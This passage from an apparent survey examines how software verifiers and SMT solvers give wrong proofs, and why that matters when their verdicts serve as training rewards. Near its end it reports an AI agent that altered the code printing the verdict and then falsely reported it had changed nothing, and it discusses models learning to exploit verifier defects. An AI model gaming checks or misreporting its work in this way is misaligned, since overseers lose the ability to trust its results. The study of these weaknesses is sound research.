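In one case, fixed-width integers were the correct model. Farias and colleagues ran ESBMC on the Python code that defines the consensus rules of the Ethereum blockchain. That code has its own unsigned integer types of limited size, and the team added support for them to ESBMC's front end. ESBMC found that a square-root function could add one to the largest possible value, get zero, and later divide by it. The report would have been a false alarm for plain Python integers, which don't overflow, but here the maintainers confirmed the fault and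 fixed it.

The rest of the paper's evidence comes from 85 small programs that the team wrote as tests, with at least one failing and one passing program per feature. ESBMC judged all of them correctly. Farias and colleagues present this as evidence of soundness, but they define soundness as never calling a correct program wrong, which doesn't exclude proving a faulty program correct. The failing programs give only weak evidence about such wrong proofs. If about 42 of the 85 were faulty and they were a random sample, a clean result would still be compatible with ESBMC wrongly proving up to 7% of faulty programs correct. The sample wasn't random, because the team wrote the programs to exercise features it had just built.

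### What happens when the loop bound is too small

The manual page for Python gives the default loop bound as 1, so ESBMC examines one iteration unless the user asks for more. The fault in this program appears later:

```
total: int = 0
for i in range(5):
    total = total + i
    assert total < 6
```

The total is 0, 1 and 3 after the first three iterations and reaches 6 in the fourth, where the assertion fails. With a bound of 1, ESBMC checks only the first iteration, when the total is still 0.

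This need not lead to a wrong proof, because ESBMC, like CBMC, can check for further iterations with what its manual calls an "unwinding assertion". The general *Usage* page gives the example of a C program that counts down from an arbitrary number. With a bound of 3, ESBMC reports the unwinding assertion as violated. The page has no such example for Python, but Python programs go through the same back end, so ESBMC should report incomplete unrolling for them too.

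With this safeguard, a correct program whose loop runs five times also fails at the default bound, and a pipeline that uses only the final verdict will count this as a fault. According to an older ESBMC manual, however, a failed unwinding assertion is a sign that the property holds up to the bound. Anyone who builds a training reward has to choose between these interpretations. If the reward treats "holds up to the bound" as "verified", the program above passes.

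ESBMC also has modes that raise the bound automatically, to at most 50 by default. While searching for faults, these modes replace the unwinding assertion with an assumption that no run needs more iterations. The ESBMC manual warns that this would normally be unsound. Falsification mode avoids the problem by never declaring a program correct. Incremental checking declares a program correct only after a separate test that all loops have ended.

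A third mode, *k*-induction, can prove programs whose loops have no fixed limit. For a given *k*, it makes up to three checks:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Base case | no violation occurs within *k* iterations |
| Forward condition | no run needs more than *k* iterations |
| Inductive step | if the property holds for *k* iterations, it holds for the next one |

ESBMC reports success if the base case holds and either the forward condition or the inductive step also holds. In the inductive step, it assigns arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, much as a deductive verifier does when it checks a loop invariant.

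CBMC handles the bound less strictly. The CProver manual, which covers CBMC, describes unwinding assertions as optional and warns that CBMC may miss bugs on longer paths if the bound is too small. The manual's page on unsound options adds that CBMC prints a warning when a user sets a bound without unwinding assertions. A pipeline that records only "verified" or "failed" would lose that warning.

### Loud and silent failures

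Some gaps cause loud failures, in which the tool stops with an error and the user knows there is no verdict. In a silent failure, the tool accepts the construct, models it wrongly and returns an ordinary verdict. Loud failures lower the share of correct programs that a verifier can prove, while silent ones can also raise the share of wrong programs it accepts.

ESBMC's list of limitations contains both kinds. The developers state the consequences of some limitations, such as those on concurrency. The other consequences in the last column are inferences.

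| Entry | Failure | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Set comprehensions | Loud | No answer |
| Several kinds of thread and lock | Loud | No answer |
| Some NumPy functions return a constant | Silent | False alarms, wrong proofs |
| Parameters of lambda functions count as floating-point numbers | Silent | False alarms, wrong proofs |
| User input never exceeds 256 characters | Silent | Wrong proofs |
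| The clock advances by exactly 1 at each reading | Silent | False alarms, wrong proofs |
| Lost updates to a variable shared between threads | Silent | Wrong proofs |
| Deadlocks between Python locks | Silent | Wrong proofs |
| Python's global interpreter lock is missing | Silent | False alarms |

The NumPy entry covers stand-ins for functions such as sine and square root. The developers call them suitable only for testing type inference, but a user who hasn't read the manual may think the verifier has checked the numerical results.

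The manual illustrates lost updates with two threads that each read a counter, add one and write the result back. If both read 0 before either writes, the counter ends at 1. ESBMC doesn't consider a thread switch between the read and the write, and reports success. It reports the fault correctly in the equivalent C program, so the gap lies in how ESBMC handles the Python version. A separate option that looks for data races does flag the conflicting writes. According to the entry on the global interpreter lock, the analysis covers more thread schedules than Python allows and can therefore only produce false alarms, but the missed fault in the shared counter is an exception.

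ESBMC accepts dictionary comprehensions, which build a dictionary from a loop in a single expression, but in its model every later lookup in that dictionary raises a `KeyError`, Python's exception for a missing key. This should produce a false alarm when a correct program looks up a key that exists.

A wrong proof becomes possible if the program catches the exception. ESBMC's *Supported Features* includes handlers for `KeyError`, so in the model every lookup would lead straight to the handler. ESBMC would then miss any fault in the code that runs after a successful lookup, because it would never examine that code. This is a deduction from two documented behaviours, not a documented run. If it is right, the entry can cause either kind of error, depending on how the program handles missing keys.

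Most entries only list a feature that ESBMC does not support, such as tuple slicing, without specifying whether the tool stops or carries on. Anyone who uses the verdicts as a reward would need to find out, because a model loses reward for using an unsupported feature if the tool stops with an error, but may gain reward if the tool carries on without reporting a problem.

The balance between the two has probably shifted as the tool has come to support more of Python. In 2025, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tried version 7.9 on two sets of Python programs and could verify none of them, because every program used some unsupported feature. The current manual lists support for dictionaries and for many list and string operations that version 7.9 lacked or restricted. More programs now reach the solver, and their verdicts depend on whether the tool models the newly supported features correctly.

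### Tools that restrict the language

Nagini and VeriPy avoid many of these problems by accepting only programs that satisfy stricter conditions. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (Lwin, 2026) presents VeriPy and compares it with Nagini, which dates from 2018.

Nagini requires type annotations and contracts, and it translates the program into the language of Viper, a general verification system. It does not support programs whose types a static checker cannot determine. In Viper's permission-based logic, code may read or change part of an object only if it holds permission to do so, and while one part of the program holds the full permission, no other part can read or change that data. This handles the problem of several names referring to one object, but programmers have to write the permissions into their specifications.

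Python doesn't enforce type annotations, so unverified code may pass something else to a verified function that expects an integer, and the proof doesn't apply to that call. This affects any project that verifies only some of its functions.

Lwin also points to a soundness problem that Eilers, Meier and Müller found in 2021 while extending Nagini. They wanted to compare two runs of the same program, for example to show that secret data cannot influence public output. The usual method is to build a "product program" that performs both runs at once, then check it with an ordinary verifier. They showed that a sound translation of the source language and a sound product construction can be unsound when combined. A verifier can therefore produce wrong proofs even if developers have checked each of its parts separately. Such interactions are a practical concern because Nagini's verdicts also serve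 as a training reward.

VeriPy translates annotated Python into Dafny or Lean. A program first has to pass a type checker and then an admission gate, which rejects syntax and operations that the translation doesn't cover. The gate admits only exact built-in types, because a programmer can define a subclass of `int` or `list` that behaves differently. A proof can use an imported library's operations only if somebody supplies an explicit model of each one.

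Some of these models are detailed. VeriPy has proved properties of CPython's calendar functions for years of any size, so it does not share ESBMC's limit on integers. It also accounts for the configured limit on converting between integers and decimal text, which was 4,300 digits in one of Lwin's studies. Python allows larger integers, but converting them fails.

Lwin used VeriPy to check whether new versions of ten functions from well-known projects behaved like the old ones. VeriPy proved four compatible, found a real difference in one, and reached no verdict on the other five. One of those five attempts was inconclusive, and VeriPy rejected the other four functions as unsupported, though later versions of the tool could handle two of them. Lwin chose the functions for their usefulness and developed the proofs interactively, so the results don't predict how VeriPy would do on arbitrary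 code.

VeriPy can also generate guards, which check at run time that a call satisfies the conditions the proof assumed. They close part of the gap between verified functions and unverified callers, but sometimes slow the code considerably. For one function from the code formatter Black, the guard raised the running time from 3.22 to 69.51 microseconds.

An audit of VeriPy found a claim that the tool had wrongly reported as proved. The Lean version allows supporting lemmas in a separate file, and that file could declare a false assumption. Lean's kernel correctly checked a theorem that held only under this assumption, but VeriPy reported the original claim as proved unconditionally. The developers now reject such declarations and keep the case as a test. The error was in the code that matched Lean's result to the user's question, not in Lean or the model of Python. Every tool of this kind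 has such code in its trusted base.

No machine-checked proof covers VeriPy's whole translation. Lwin verified 25 components with both Dafny and Lean, and all passed, but the two routes share a front end. An error there can affect both, which makes the second verifier less useful. The project also compared the translated programs with real Python on many inputs, including more than 146,000 calendar cases. This is good evidence against common translation errors, though Lwin stresses that matching runs do not prove the translation correct.

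### Mopsa and the lack of a language standard

Mopsa is an abstract interpretation platform. Its Python analysis looks for exceptions that would interrupt the program and doesn't need type annotations. Monat (2021) explains the analysis in the lecture *Static Type and Value Analysis by Abstract Interpretation of Python Programs*.

One example is a function that averages the elements of its argument. It works on a list of numbers, a range, or a dictionary whose keys are 0 and 1, but fails on an empty list because the loop variable never gets a value. No single type is correct for this function, so Mopsa analyses it in the context of the program that calls it. For a list of five to ten numbers between 0 and 20, Mopsa infers that the loop counter is never negative and can use this to show that the final division is safe. The ranges it computes may extend to infinity, because Python's integers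 have no fixed maximum size.

Such an analysis is sound only if it correctly describes what each operation does. Python has no official standard that defines this, so the reference is CPython, the main interpreter. Monat's team therefore read CPython's source code, wrote small tests and turned what they learned into formal rules. Even `+` needs a flowchart, because Python may call the addition method of either operand, depending on their classes, and may try the other operand's method if the first does not support the operation. Programmers can also redefine what happens when a program reads an attribute of an object.

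The team considered three earlier formal accounts of Python but wrote its own, partly because the effort of understanding them could go into reading CPython directly. Its rules link to the matching lines of the interpreter so that others can audit them. As of 2021, the team had tested the rules only by running the analysis, and had not executed them on concrete programs to compare the results with Python's. If somebody misread CPython when writing a rule, the rule would be wrong, and every proof that used it would rely on the same error.

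For JavaScript, Monat names two works: a 2009 type analysis by Jensen, Møller and Thiemann, and a 2014 machine-checked definition of the language by Bodin and colleagues. JavaScript has an official standard, ECMAScript, so a formal definition can follow a written text instead of an interpreter's source code, which makes errors in the model easier to find. Neither work is a verifier that checks programs against pre- and postconditions. Such a tool would also have to handle types and object structures that are fixed only at run time.

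### Translation by a language model

Language models can translate much more of Python than the handwritten front ends, but they may correct bugs in the program while translating it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) measured how often this happens in *PyVeritas*. PyVeritas prompts a language model to translate a Python program into an equivalent C program, given a description of its purpose and one or more assertions. It runs both versions on the assertions and then passes the C version to CBMC. If CBMC verifies the C version, PyVeritas reports the Python program as verified.

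This worked well on correct programs. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the best of four models, CBMC verified 83.7% of the programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and 92.0% of a set of student assignments. These figures count only translations that human reviewers judged equivalent to the original. However, the assertions in the published examples call the function with fixed arguments, such as "with 5 sweets and a limit of 2, the result is 3". Proving such an assertion establishes no more about the function's results than running the Python program once.

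Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then inserted two kinds of fault into the Python programs. One repeated an assignment with a constant added, and the other swapped a comparison operator. When Qwen2.5-Coder translated the LiveCodeBench programs into C, it removed 81.4% of the faulty assignments and 62.6% of the wrong comparisons. In those cases, the C program was correct even though the Python program was still faulty.

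PyVeritas discards a C translation that fails an assertion the Python program passes. The published description gives no rule for the opposite case, where the Python program fails and the translation passes. A translation that removes a fault from the Python program can therefore apparently go on to CBMC and produce a wrong proof. If this happens every time a fault is removed, the chance *a* of accepting a wrong program equals the share of faults that translation removes. The table applies the formula for selecting programs by verdict to a model whose programs are wrong 40% of the time.

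| Translating model | Correct programs verified | Faulty assignments removed | Wrong share | Wrong comparisons removed | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 83.7% | 81.4% | 39% | 62.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 65.1% | 69.5% | 42% | 42.9% | 31% |
| GraniteCode | 55.9% | 36.7% | 30% | 15.2% | 15% |
| Llama3.2 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 35% | 17.7% | 22% |

With the faulty assignments, the filter would do almost nothing for Qwen2.5-Coder, and for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 the accepted programs would be worse than the unfiltered ones. The model that translates correct programs best is poor at exposing wrong ones. Real mistakes may be harder to repair than these inserted faults, so the true figures could be lower. Rejecting any program whose Python version fails an assertion would catch the cases tested here, but not faults that don't make an assertion fail.

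Part of the cause is that the prompt describes what the program should do. When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska left out this description, Qwen2.5-Coder removed 53.3% of the faulty assignments and 23.5% of the wrong comparisons, and its success on correct programs fell only to 80.4%. They call the description's effect marginal, which fits some of their results but not these. Even without the description, the prompt still contained the assertion, and so the expected answer.

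Translations can also differ from the original in ways that reviewers overlook. In one published example, a Python program repeatedly halves a number, rounding down, until it reaches zero, but Qwen2.5-Coder's C translation rounds towards zero. With the example's inputs, the number starts at −2, so the C loop ends while the Python loop gets stuck at −1. The translation keeps the inserted fault, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describe the program's meaning as preserved. CBMC rejected this program anyway, but the same difference could hide an endless loop in another program.

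*TrustedCode* (2026) relies more on language models. One prompt adds types to AI-written Python, another translates the result into WhyML, the language of the verifier Why3, and a third repairs the translation when Why3 reports errors. The repair loop can hide a real fault in the Python program, because the model can make the resulting error disappear by changing the translation. PyVeritas also prompts the model for a new translation and includes the reason the last one failed, but it does this before verification, when the C program doesn't compile or fails an assertion that the Python program passes.

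*PastaLean* (2026) avoids language models in this role for that reason. It translates Python into Lean by fixed rules and covers only part of the language. Its developers argue that an error in such rules is very unlikely to turn an incorrect Python program into a correct Lean one. That is plausible for most errors, because fixed rules don't use the program's purpose to correct its mistakes. But ESBMC also translates by fixed rules, and in its shared-counter example the translation turns a faulty program into one that passes verification. Such errors affect fewer kinds of program than a language model's repairs do, but they are the same every time, so a model in training can learn them.

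## Tests that look for wrong, late and unstable verdicts

Developers can list only the gaps they know about. To find others, researchers run a verifier on large numbers of programs and look for wrong verdicts. Knowing the right verdict is difficult because no algorithm can determine it for every program. Researchers can construct programs whose correct verdict is known in advance, or run each program and see whether it violates its specification. They also compare several tools on the same input, or rewrite a program without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes.

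These tests count defects rather than measure error rates. Testers usually avoid inputs that trigger a defect they have already reported, so each defect counts once, whether it affects one program in ten or one in a billion. The counts therefore don't measure *a*, the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong program, but they do show which parts of the tools fail and how many of the defects developers repair.

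### Programs with a known outcome

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues built XDsmith, which generates programs to test Dafny's verifier and compilers (*Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, 2022). The programs contain no loops or recursion and take no input, so each has only one possible run. XDsmith performs that run, records the values that enter and leave each method, and writes them into the program as pre- and postconditions. It then adds assertions that are true of the recorded values, or deliberately false. For instance, if an expression had the value −1, XDsmith might assert that −2 times the expression is positive. The verifier should accept the program if every assertion is true and reject it otherwise.

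Over three months, XDsmith generated about 100,000 programs a day and found 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. Nineteen were in the compilers and 11 in the verifier. Eight of the verifier bugs caused false alarms, and three made the verifier accept programs it should have rejected.

The tests designed to catch wrong proofs caught none of these three bugs. Two turned up during tests of the compilers, and the team noticed the third while writing down Dafny's rules for the generator. The paper describes two of the three, and both are missing checks on whether a program is legal, such as a check that every new array has a length, rather than mistaken proofs of assertions. When the paper appeared, the developers had fixed eight of the 31 bugs, none of them in the verifier.

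This is mildly reassuring about Dafny, but the tests were easy. The verifier only had to follow a single run with known numbers to check an assertion. The programs had no loop invariants and no claims about all elements of an array, which are among the hardest for a verifier to handle.

In *Constraint-Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024) set harder tasks, in which the verifier has to consider every possible input to the program. Their tool, Minotaur, starts from a logical formula that is already known either to have a solution or to have none. It translates the formula into the conditions of a C program, so that a run reaches an error only if its input satisfies the formula. If the formula has a solution, a verifier that reports "verified" has produced a wrong proof, and if it has none, a reported violation is a false alarm.

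The team tested 11 tools, four of which belong to a single project called Ultimate. It found defects in all of them, and defects that cause wrong proofs in all but CBMC and 2LS. The table shows the results as of October 2024 and omits one defect that only caused a crash.

| Project | Defects causing wrong proofs | Of these, fixed | Defects causing false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 5 | 4 | 1 |
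| CPAchecker | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Mopsa | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SeaHorn | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CBMC | 0 | – | 2 |
| 2LS | 0 | – | 1 |

The team spent about ten months looking for wrong proofs and about three looking for false alarms, so the larger number of wrong-proof defects doesn't mean they are more common. A single defect can also cause both. Fleischmann and colleagues reported one ESBMC defect as a false alarm, and after a small change to the test program, the same defect caused a wrong proof.

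*Automated soundness testing of program analyzers* (Fleischmann, 2024), an earlier account of the same project, gives causes for the first ten wrong-proof defects, though some are best guesses. Five involved integer overflow or conversions between number types, three involved the meaning of operators, and two involved arrays. For example, CPAchecker treated the operation that flips every bit of a number as if it meant "any value outside this range". One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the defects. These are ordinary gaps in how verifiers model C, a language that has a written standard and decades of verification work behind it.

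Some of the defects appear only under particular settings. All three ESBMC defects that Fleischmann describes were in the tool's interval analysis, which estimates the range of each variable. A Mopsa defect came from a library that Mopsa uses for numerical reasoning. The library's developers had already fixed the defect, but Mopsa still used the last official release, which lacked the fix.

All these test programs were in C, so they didn't exercise the Python front ends of ESBMC and Mopsa. But ESBMC uses the same back end for Python programs, so defects there could affect them too. A related paper, *Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues* (Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues, 2024), found 24 more issues in program analysers, 16 of which involved missed violations.

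### Running the program to check the verdict

Dafny translates each program into Boogie, an intermediate language whose verifier produces the proof obligations for Z3. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia tested this middle layer in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025). They wrote precise rules for running programs in a small part of the Boogie language, generated three million programs, and compared Boogie's verdict on each program with what happened when it ran.

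About two million of the programs contained naming or type errors, which Boogie caught every time. The other million tested its proofs. When run, 667,408 of these programs violated an assertion. Boogie rejected 667,397 of those and timed out on the other 11, so it produced no wrong proofs. If the true rate of wrong proofs for such programs were above one in 200,000, finding none in this test would be unlikely.

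That bound applies only to programs like the ones in the test. Each was a single procedure with whole-number and true-or-false variables, and had no inputs, calls, arrays or statements about all values of a variable. Losavio and colleagues also point out that triggering a solver defect usually takes a specially built formula, which a random program is unlikely to produce. The programs a model writes during training are not random, so the same may not be true of them.

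Boogie raised false alarms on about 65,000 of the 331,000 correct programs, or 20%. Many of these programs had loops without the invariants that a deductive verifier needs. When the team switched on a feature that guesses invariants, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%. But missing invariants did not explain every false alarm. Of 40 rejected programs that the team inspected by hand, 23 should have needed no invariant, because the assertion was in code that could never run.

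### Testing the solver and the compiler

A verifier built on an SMT solver inherits the solver's errors. Winterer (2024), in *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers*, reports on a five-year search for bugs in Z3 and in CVC4, a rival solver whose successor is cvc5. One of its methods, semantic fusion, combines two formulas with known answers. Take these two, each of which has a solution:

```
x > 0 and x > 1
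y < 0 and y < 1
```

Semantic fusion introduces a new variable z, defined as x + y. Wherever x appears, z − y has the same value, and wherever y appears, z − x does. Replacing some of the occurrences gives a single, more tangled formula:

```
x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1
```

This formula must also have a solution, such as x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" is wrong, and a verifier would count that result as a proof.

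A simpler method, operator mutation, found many more bugs, 1,254 in all, including 312 soundness bugs. It replaces one operator in a formula with another that takes and returns the same types, such as "less than" with "at most". Because the right answer for the new formula is unknown, the method runs both solvers on it and checks whether they disagree.

The whole campaign, from July 2019 to July 2024, found 1,825 bugs. Of these, 483 were soundness bugs, with 395 in Z3 and 88 in CVC4 or cvc5. Developers had fixed 349 of the soundness bugs, and 286 of the 483 occurred in the solvers' default modes. The campaign tested for wrong answers in both directions, but only a wrong "unsatisfiable" can produce a wrong proof, while a wrong "satisfiable" causes a false alarm. Winterer's later experiments, which worked through small formulas systematically, suggest that recent versions of both solvers give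 fewer wrong answers.

Such a bug matters only if the verifier produces formulas that trigger it. Philipp found that Z3 gives wrong answers about finite sets by default, and about some integer problems under two optional settings. Verus never sends Z3 formulas about finite sets and uses neither setting, so no program can trigger these bugs through Verus. This probably explains why random tests of Dafny and Boogie find no mistaken proofs despite hundreds of solver bugs.

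Compilers need their own tests, because a correct proof about the source code is of little use if the compiled program behaves differently. Dafny can compile a program to Python and several other languages. *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) presents two program generators, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, whose programs include features that XDsmith leaves out, such as loops and classes. Both tools compile each program to several languages, run the results and compare the outputs.

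The two tools found 24 new bugs. Nine of them, which the team calls soundness issues, made the compiled program crash or compute a wrong result. These nine aren't wrong proofs, and the team had switched the verifier off to test faster. The other 15 stopped the compiler or made it produce code that the next compiler rejected. Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 of the 24 bugs and fixed nine when the paper appeared.

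Comparing the outputs of different compilers can't reveal an error they all share. Irfan and colleagues found one where all of Dafny's compilers translated "contains this set" as "is contained in this set", so the compiled programs agreed on the wrong answer. XDsmith detected the error only because the verifier gave the right answer. To catch such errors, fuzz-d includes an interpreter that shares no code with Dafny.

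*Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson, 2025) describes a system that runs fuzz-d briefly on each proposed change to the compiler. The system found three more bugs, but most of its reports on an unfinished part of the compiler were of no use to the developers.

### Defects that AI systems found in 2026

Until recently, specialists needed months or years to find such defects. In 2026, AI systems helped find several, which makes it more plausible that a coding agent could find one while trying to get its own code accepted.

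In Philipp's project, AI agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote solver extensions, proof checkers and proofs that the checkers are correct. The agents then checked existing tools against these verified checkers and other independent sources of the right answer. One widely used checker accepted a final proof step that had no justification, and another misread numbers written in an unusual way. Clasp, a solver for logic programs, reported that a problem with two solutions had none.

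Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. By 21 November, clasp's maintainers had fixed both defects reported in it, and Z3's maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. The maintainer of one checker had confirmed a defect that was already absent from the development version. The developers of drat-trim, another checker, had not yet replied.

Lean's kernel is much smaller than Z3, but AI systems have contributed to finding defects there too. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean team's account of the second of the two kernel bugs from July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and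 reported the bug, and the Lean team released a fix within an hour.

A third defect was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company's staff found it in September while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. A function that extracts part of a text string behaved wrongly, so Lean displayed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The defect affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the Lean team has since fixed it.

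People notice a false proof of a famous statement because they would be astonished if the statement were true. A verifier accepting a sorting function surprises no one, so a wrong proof that the function is correct could go unnoticed for much longer.

These discoveries still didn't come from ordinary coding work. Philipp's agents and the staff at Trail of Bits were examining the tools themselves, and Philipp's agents could compare several of them. A coding agent usually sees only one verifier's verdict. But in training, a model can learn from a defect without recognising it.

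An agent may also find it easier to attack the code around a verifier than the verifier itself. Philipp asked AI agents to get false claims past the project's checks, and most refused or stopped because of their safety training. Before that, one agent had altered the code that prints the verdict, then claimed in its final report that it had made nothing.

### Verdicts that depend on how the program is written

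A verifier can also fail on a correct program because of details that have no effect on what the program does. Chen and Furia (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, describe a Boogie program with five declarations. The order of declarations has no meaning in Boogie, so all 120 orders are the same program, but Boogie verified exactly half of them. Chen and Furia could find no simple rule for which ones would pass.

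The cause seems to be the way Boogie presents the problem to its solver, Z3. Why3, another verifier, proved translations of all 120 versions using the same solver.

To find out how common this is, Chen and Furia wrote a tool called µgie, which makes harmless changes to programs that Boogie can verify. For example, it reorders declarations, or swaps the two branches of a conditional and negates the condition. It produced more than 87,000 variants from 135 programs. At least one variant failed to verify for 16 of the programs, or 12%. Large programs that used many language features were especially fragile.

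The study is from 2018, and Boogie and Z3 have changed since, but Losavio and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2025. In one of their programs, Boogie reported that an assertion might fail even though it was inside a loop that never runs. The false alarm disappeared when they turned on the search for invariants, although the proof needs no invariant. It returned when they added more statements after the assertion.

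Instability mainly affects *t*, the chance that a verifier accepts a correct program. For the program with five declarations, *t* is 0.5 if the order is random. A pipeline could submit several orders and accept the program if any of them passes, which would raise *t* to about 0.97 with five tries. This only uses more computing time if the verifier is sound, but with an unsound verifier, each version of a wrong program is another chance of a wrong proof. Chen and Furia also applied their changes to programs that Boogie had rejected, and found that the changes were unlikely to make a rejected program pass. However, they didn't choose the changes to get programs accepted, whereas an agent might.

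Chen and Furia describe programmers who waste effort repairing faults that don't exist or adding unnecessary annotations. An agent that edits its code until the errors disappear could do the same, and might replace a correct program with a wrong one. In training, a model would learn to prefer whatever layout suits the verifier. This does little harm to the code, but the model may need to learn a different layout for the verifier's next version.

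Timeouts have similar causes. Boogie usually needed only seconds for the programs in the 2025 study, but 26 of the roughly one million it tried to prove reached the one-hour limit. Losavio and colleagues inspected such programs and found nothing unusual in them. Eleven of the 26 violated an assertion and the other 15 were correct, so a timeout was poor evidence of whether a program was correct.

Solver developers appear to fix bugs that cause slow answers less often than bugs that cause wrong ones. Winterer's campaign reported 114 performance bugs in Z3 and CVC4/cvc5, and developers had fixed 43 (38%) of them, compared with 72% of the soundness bugs. Its results also suggest that newer releases of Z3 have become slower. Upgrading the solver can therefore turn a "verified" verdict into a timeout for the same program, so comparing success rates across training runs requires keeping the solver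 version and time limit fixed.

### Proofs that a second program can check

One reply to these findings is to check a witness for each "unsatisfiable" answer, as Philipp's system does, instead of trusting the solver. Philipp illustrates the idea with four conditions on two statements, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of true and false for x and y satisfies all four conditions. A solver may need a long search to discover this kind of fact, but the witness for it can be short. Here it has two steps. The first uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that x must be true, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail. The second uses conditions 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction, because when x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails. The witness lists which conditions to use and in what order, so the checker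 only has to follow those steps, and a program that simple is small enough to prove correct.

Real witnesses also have to justify steps about arithmetic and claims of the form "for all". Philipp's agents extended Z3 to write such witnesses and built two separate checkers, each with its own proof of correctness. Checking all 3,726 answers and the last translation step before the solver took 1,345 seconds, and the verification itself took 1,405 seconds, so the checks roughly doubled the running time.

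The witness proves only that the formula sent to Z3 has no solution. Whether the program is correct depends on other layers as well:

| Layer | Protection in Philipp's system |
|---|---|
| The specification says what people want | Human review |
| Verus translates Rust into its intermediate language | None |
| Verus turns the intermediate language into solver formulas | A second program recomputes each formula and compares the two |
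| Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" | Verified checkers examine the witness |
| The Rust compiler produces the running program | None |

The unprotected translation from Rust is a weakness. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the translation code in the version of Verus that the project uses. Each lets an ordinary program with no unproved assumptions pass even though one of its postconditions is false. In these cases, Verus sends Z3 a formula that has no solution, so Z3's answer is correct, the witness is valid, and every check succeeds.

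Protecting a layer is also difficult. The rules for checking the solver formulas failed four of six reviews by separate AI agents, although the program that applied the rules had reported complete success every time. In one case, two programs read the same symbol differently, which let a false claim pass both. The agents fixed this, then compared how the two programs read two million altered inputs and found no other disagreement. But nearly all the agents used the same model, and Philipp warns that separate reviews by the same model may share mistakes.

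Philipp then planted defects throughout the system to test it. The checkers rejected all five false witnesses, and the check on the last translation step stopped all 39 attacks on it. The tests found six gaps, all in the ordinary code and procedures around these checks. For example, some planted changes to protected specifications and some hidden assumptions got through. After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect. This is weaker evidence than stopping new defects would be, because the agents knew about the planted ones when they wrote the repairs.

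A witness is also useless if it is for a different problem from the one the solver was given. Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignored commands that withdraw earlier statements, so it gave a valid proof about a problem that still contained the withdrawn statements. Philipp's checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem Sundance had written down. To catch this error, a checker has to read the original input itself.

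Losavio and colleagues cite two similar projects for the tools behind Nagini, the Python verifier. One checks how Boogie derives its proof obligations, and the other checks how Viper translates its own language into Boogie. In both, each run produces a proof that the translation was sound. Nagini translates Python into Viper's language, so these methods could cover some of the later steps between a Python program and the solver, but not the first step, from Python to Viper. If that step misrepresented how Python handles a number, a list or a method call, the result would be a correct proof about a different program.

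## What the software verification competition shows about reliability

Estimating how often a verifier's verdicts are wrong requires a fixed set of programs with known answers. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has provided one since 2012 for verifiers that work without human help. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 15th edition, which evaluated 74 verifiers.

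### Tasks and scores

A task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. The C tasks cover six properties, including memory safety, termination and the absence of integer overflow. In the largest group, the 14,375 reachability tasks, the verifier must decide whether any execution of the program can call a particular function that marks an error. In the Java tasks, it must decide whether all assertions hold, or whether the program can throw a runtime exception. Each verifier run may use 15 minutes of CPU time and 15 GB of memory, and nobody supplies loop invariants.

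A verifier can answer "correct", report a violation, or give no answer. It then gets these points:

| Verdict | Program is correct | Program violates the property |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | +2 | −32 (wrong proof) |
| "Violation" | −16 (false alarm) | +1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

Since giving no answer costs nothing, a verdict is worth giving only if its expected score is above zero. Suppose that a "correct" verdict is right with probability *q*. Its expected score is then

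```
2q − 32(1 − q) = 34q − 32
```

If a verifier's answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is 34*q* − 32 for a claim that the program is correct and 17*q* − 16 for a reported violation. Both are positive only if *q* is above 32/34, or about 94%, which makes guessing a bad strategy. About 67% of the C programs are correct, so a tool that always answered "correct" would lose an average of about 9 points per task.

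But 94% is a low standard for a gate or a training reward, since a tool can be wrong in 5% of its "correct" verdicts and still gain points from them overall. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would require a penalty of about 2,000 points for a wrong proof. Verifiers don't usually estimate *q* for each program, but their developers have to decide whether to switch on a fast analysis that is sometimes wrong, and under this scoring the risk can be worth taking.

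### How often the medalists were wrong

The table shows the three medalists in C overall, in two of its six parts, and in Java. "Solved" means the tool earned points. "Unconfirmed" means the verdict was right but no second tool confirmed the required evidence. The table gives wrong proofs as a percentage of all violating programs in the category, and false alarms as a percentage of all correct programs. Both program totals come from the results page of SV-COMP (2026).

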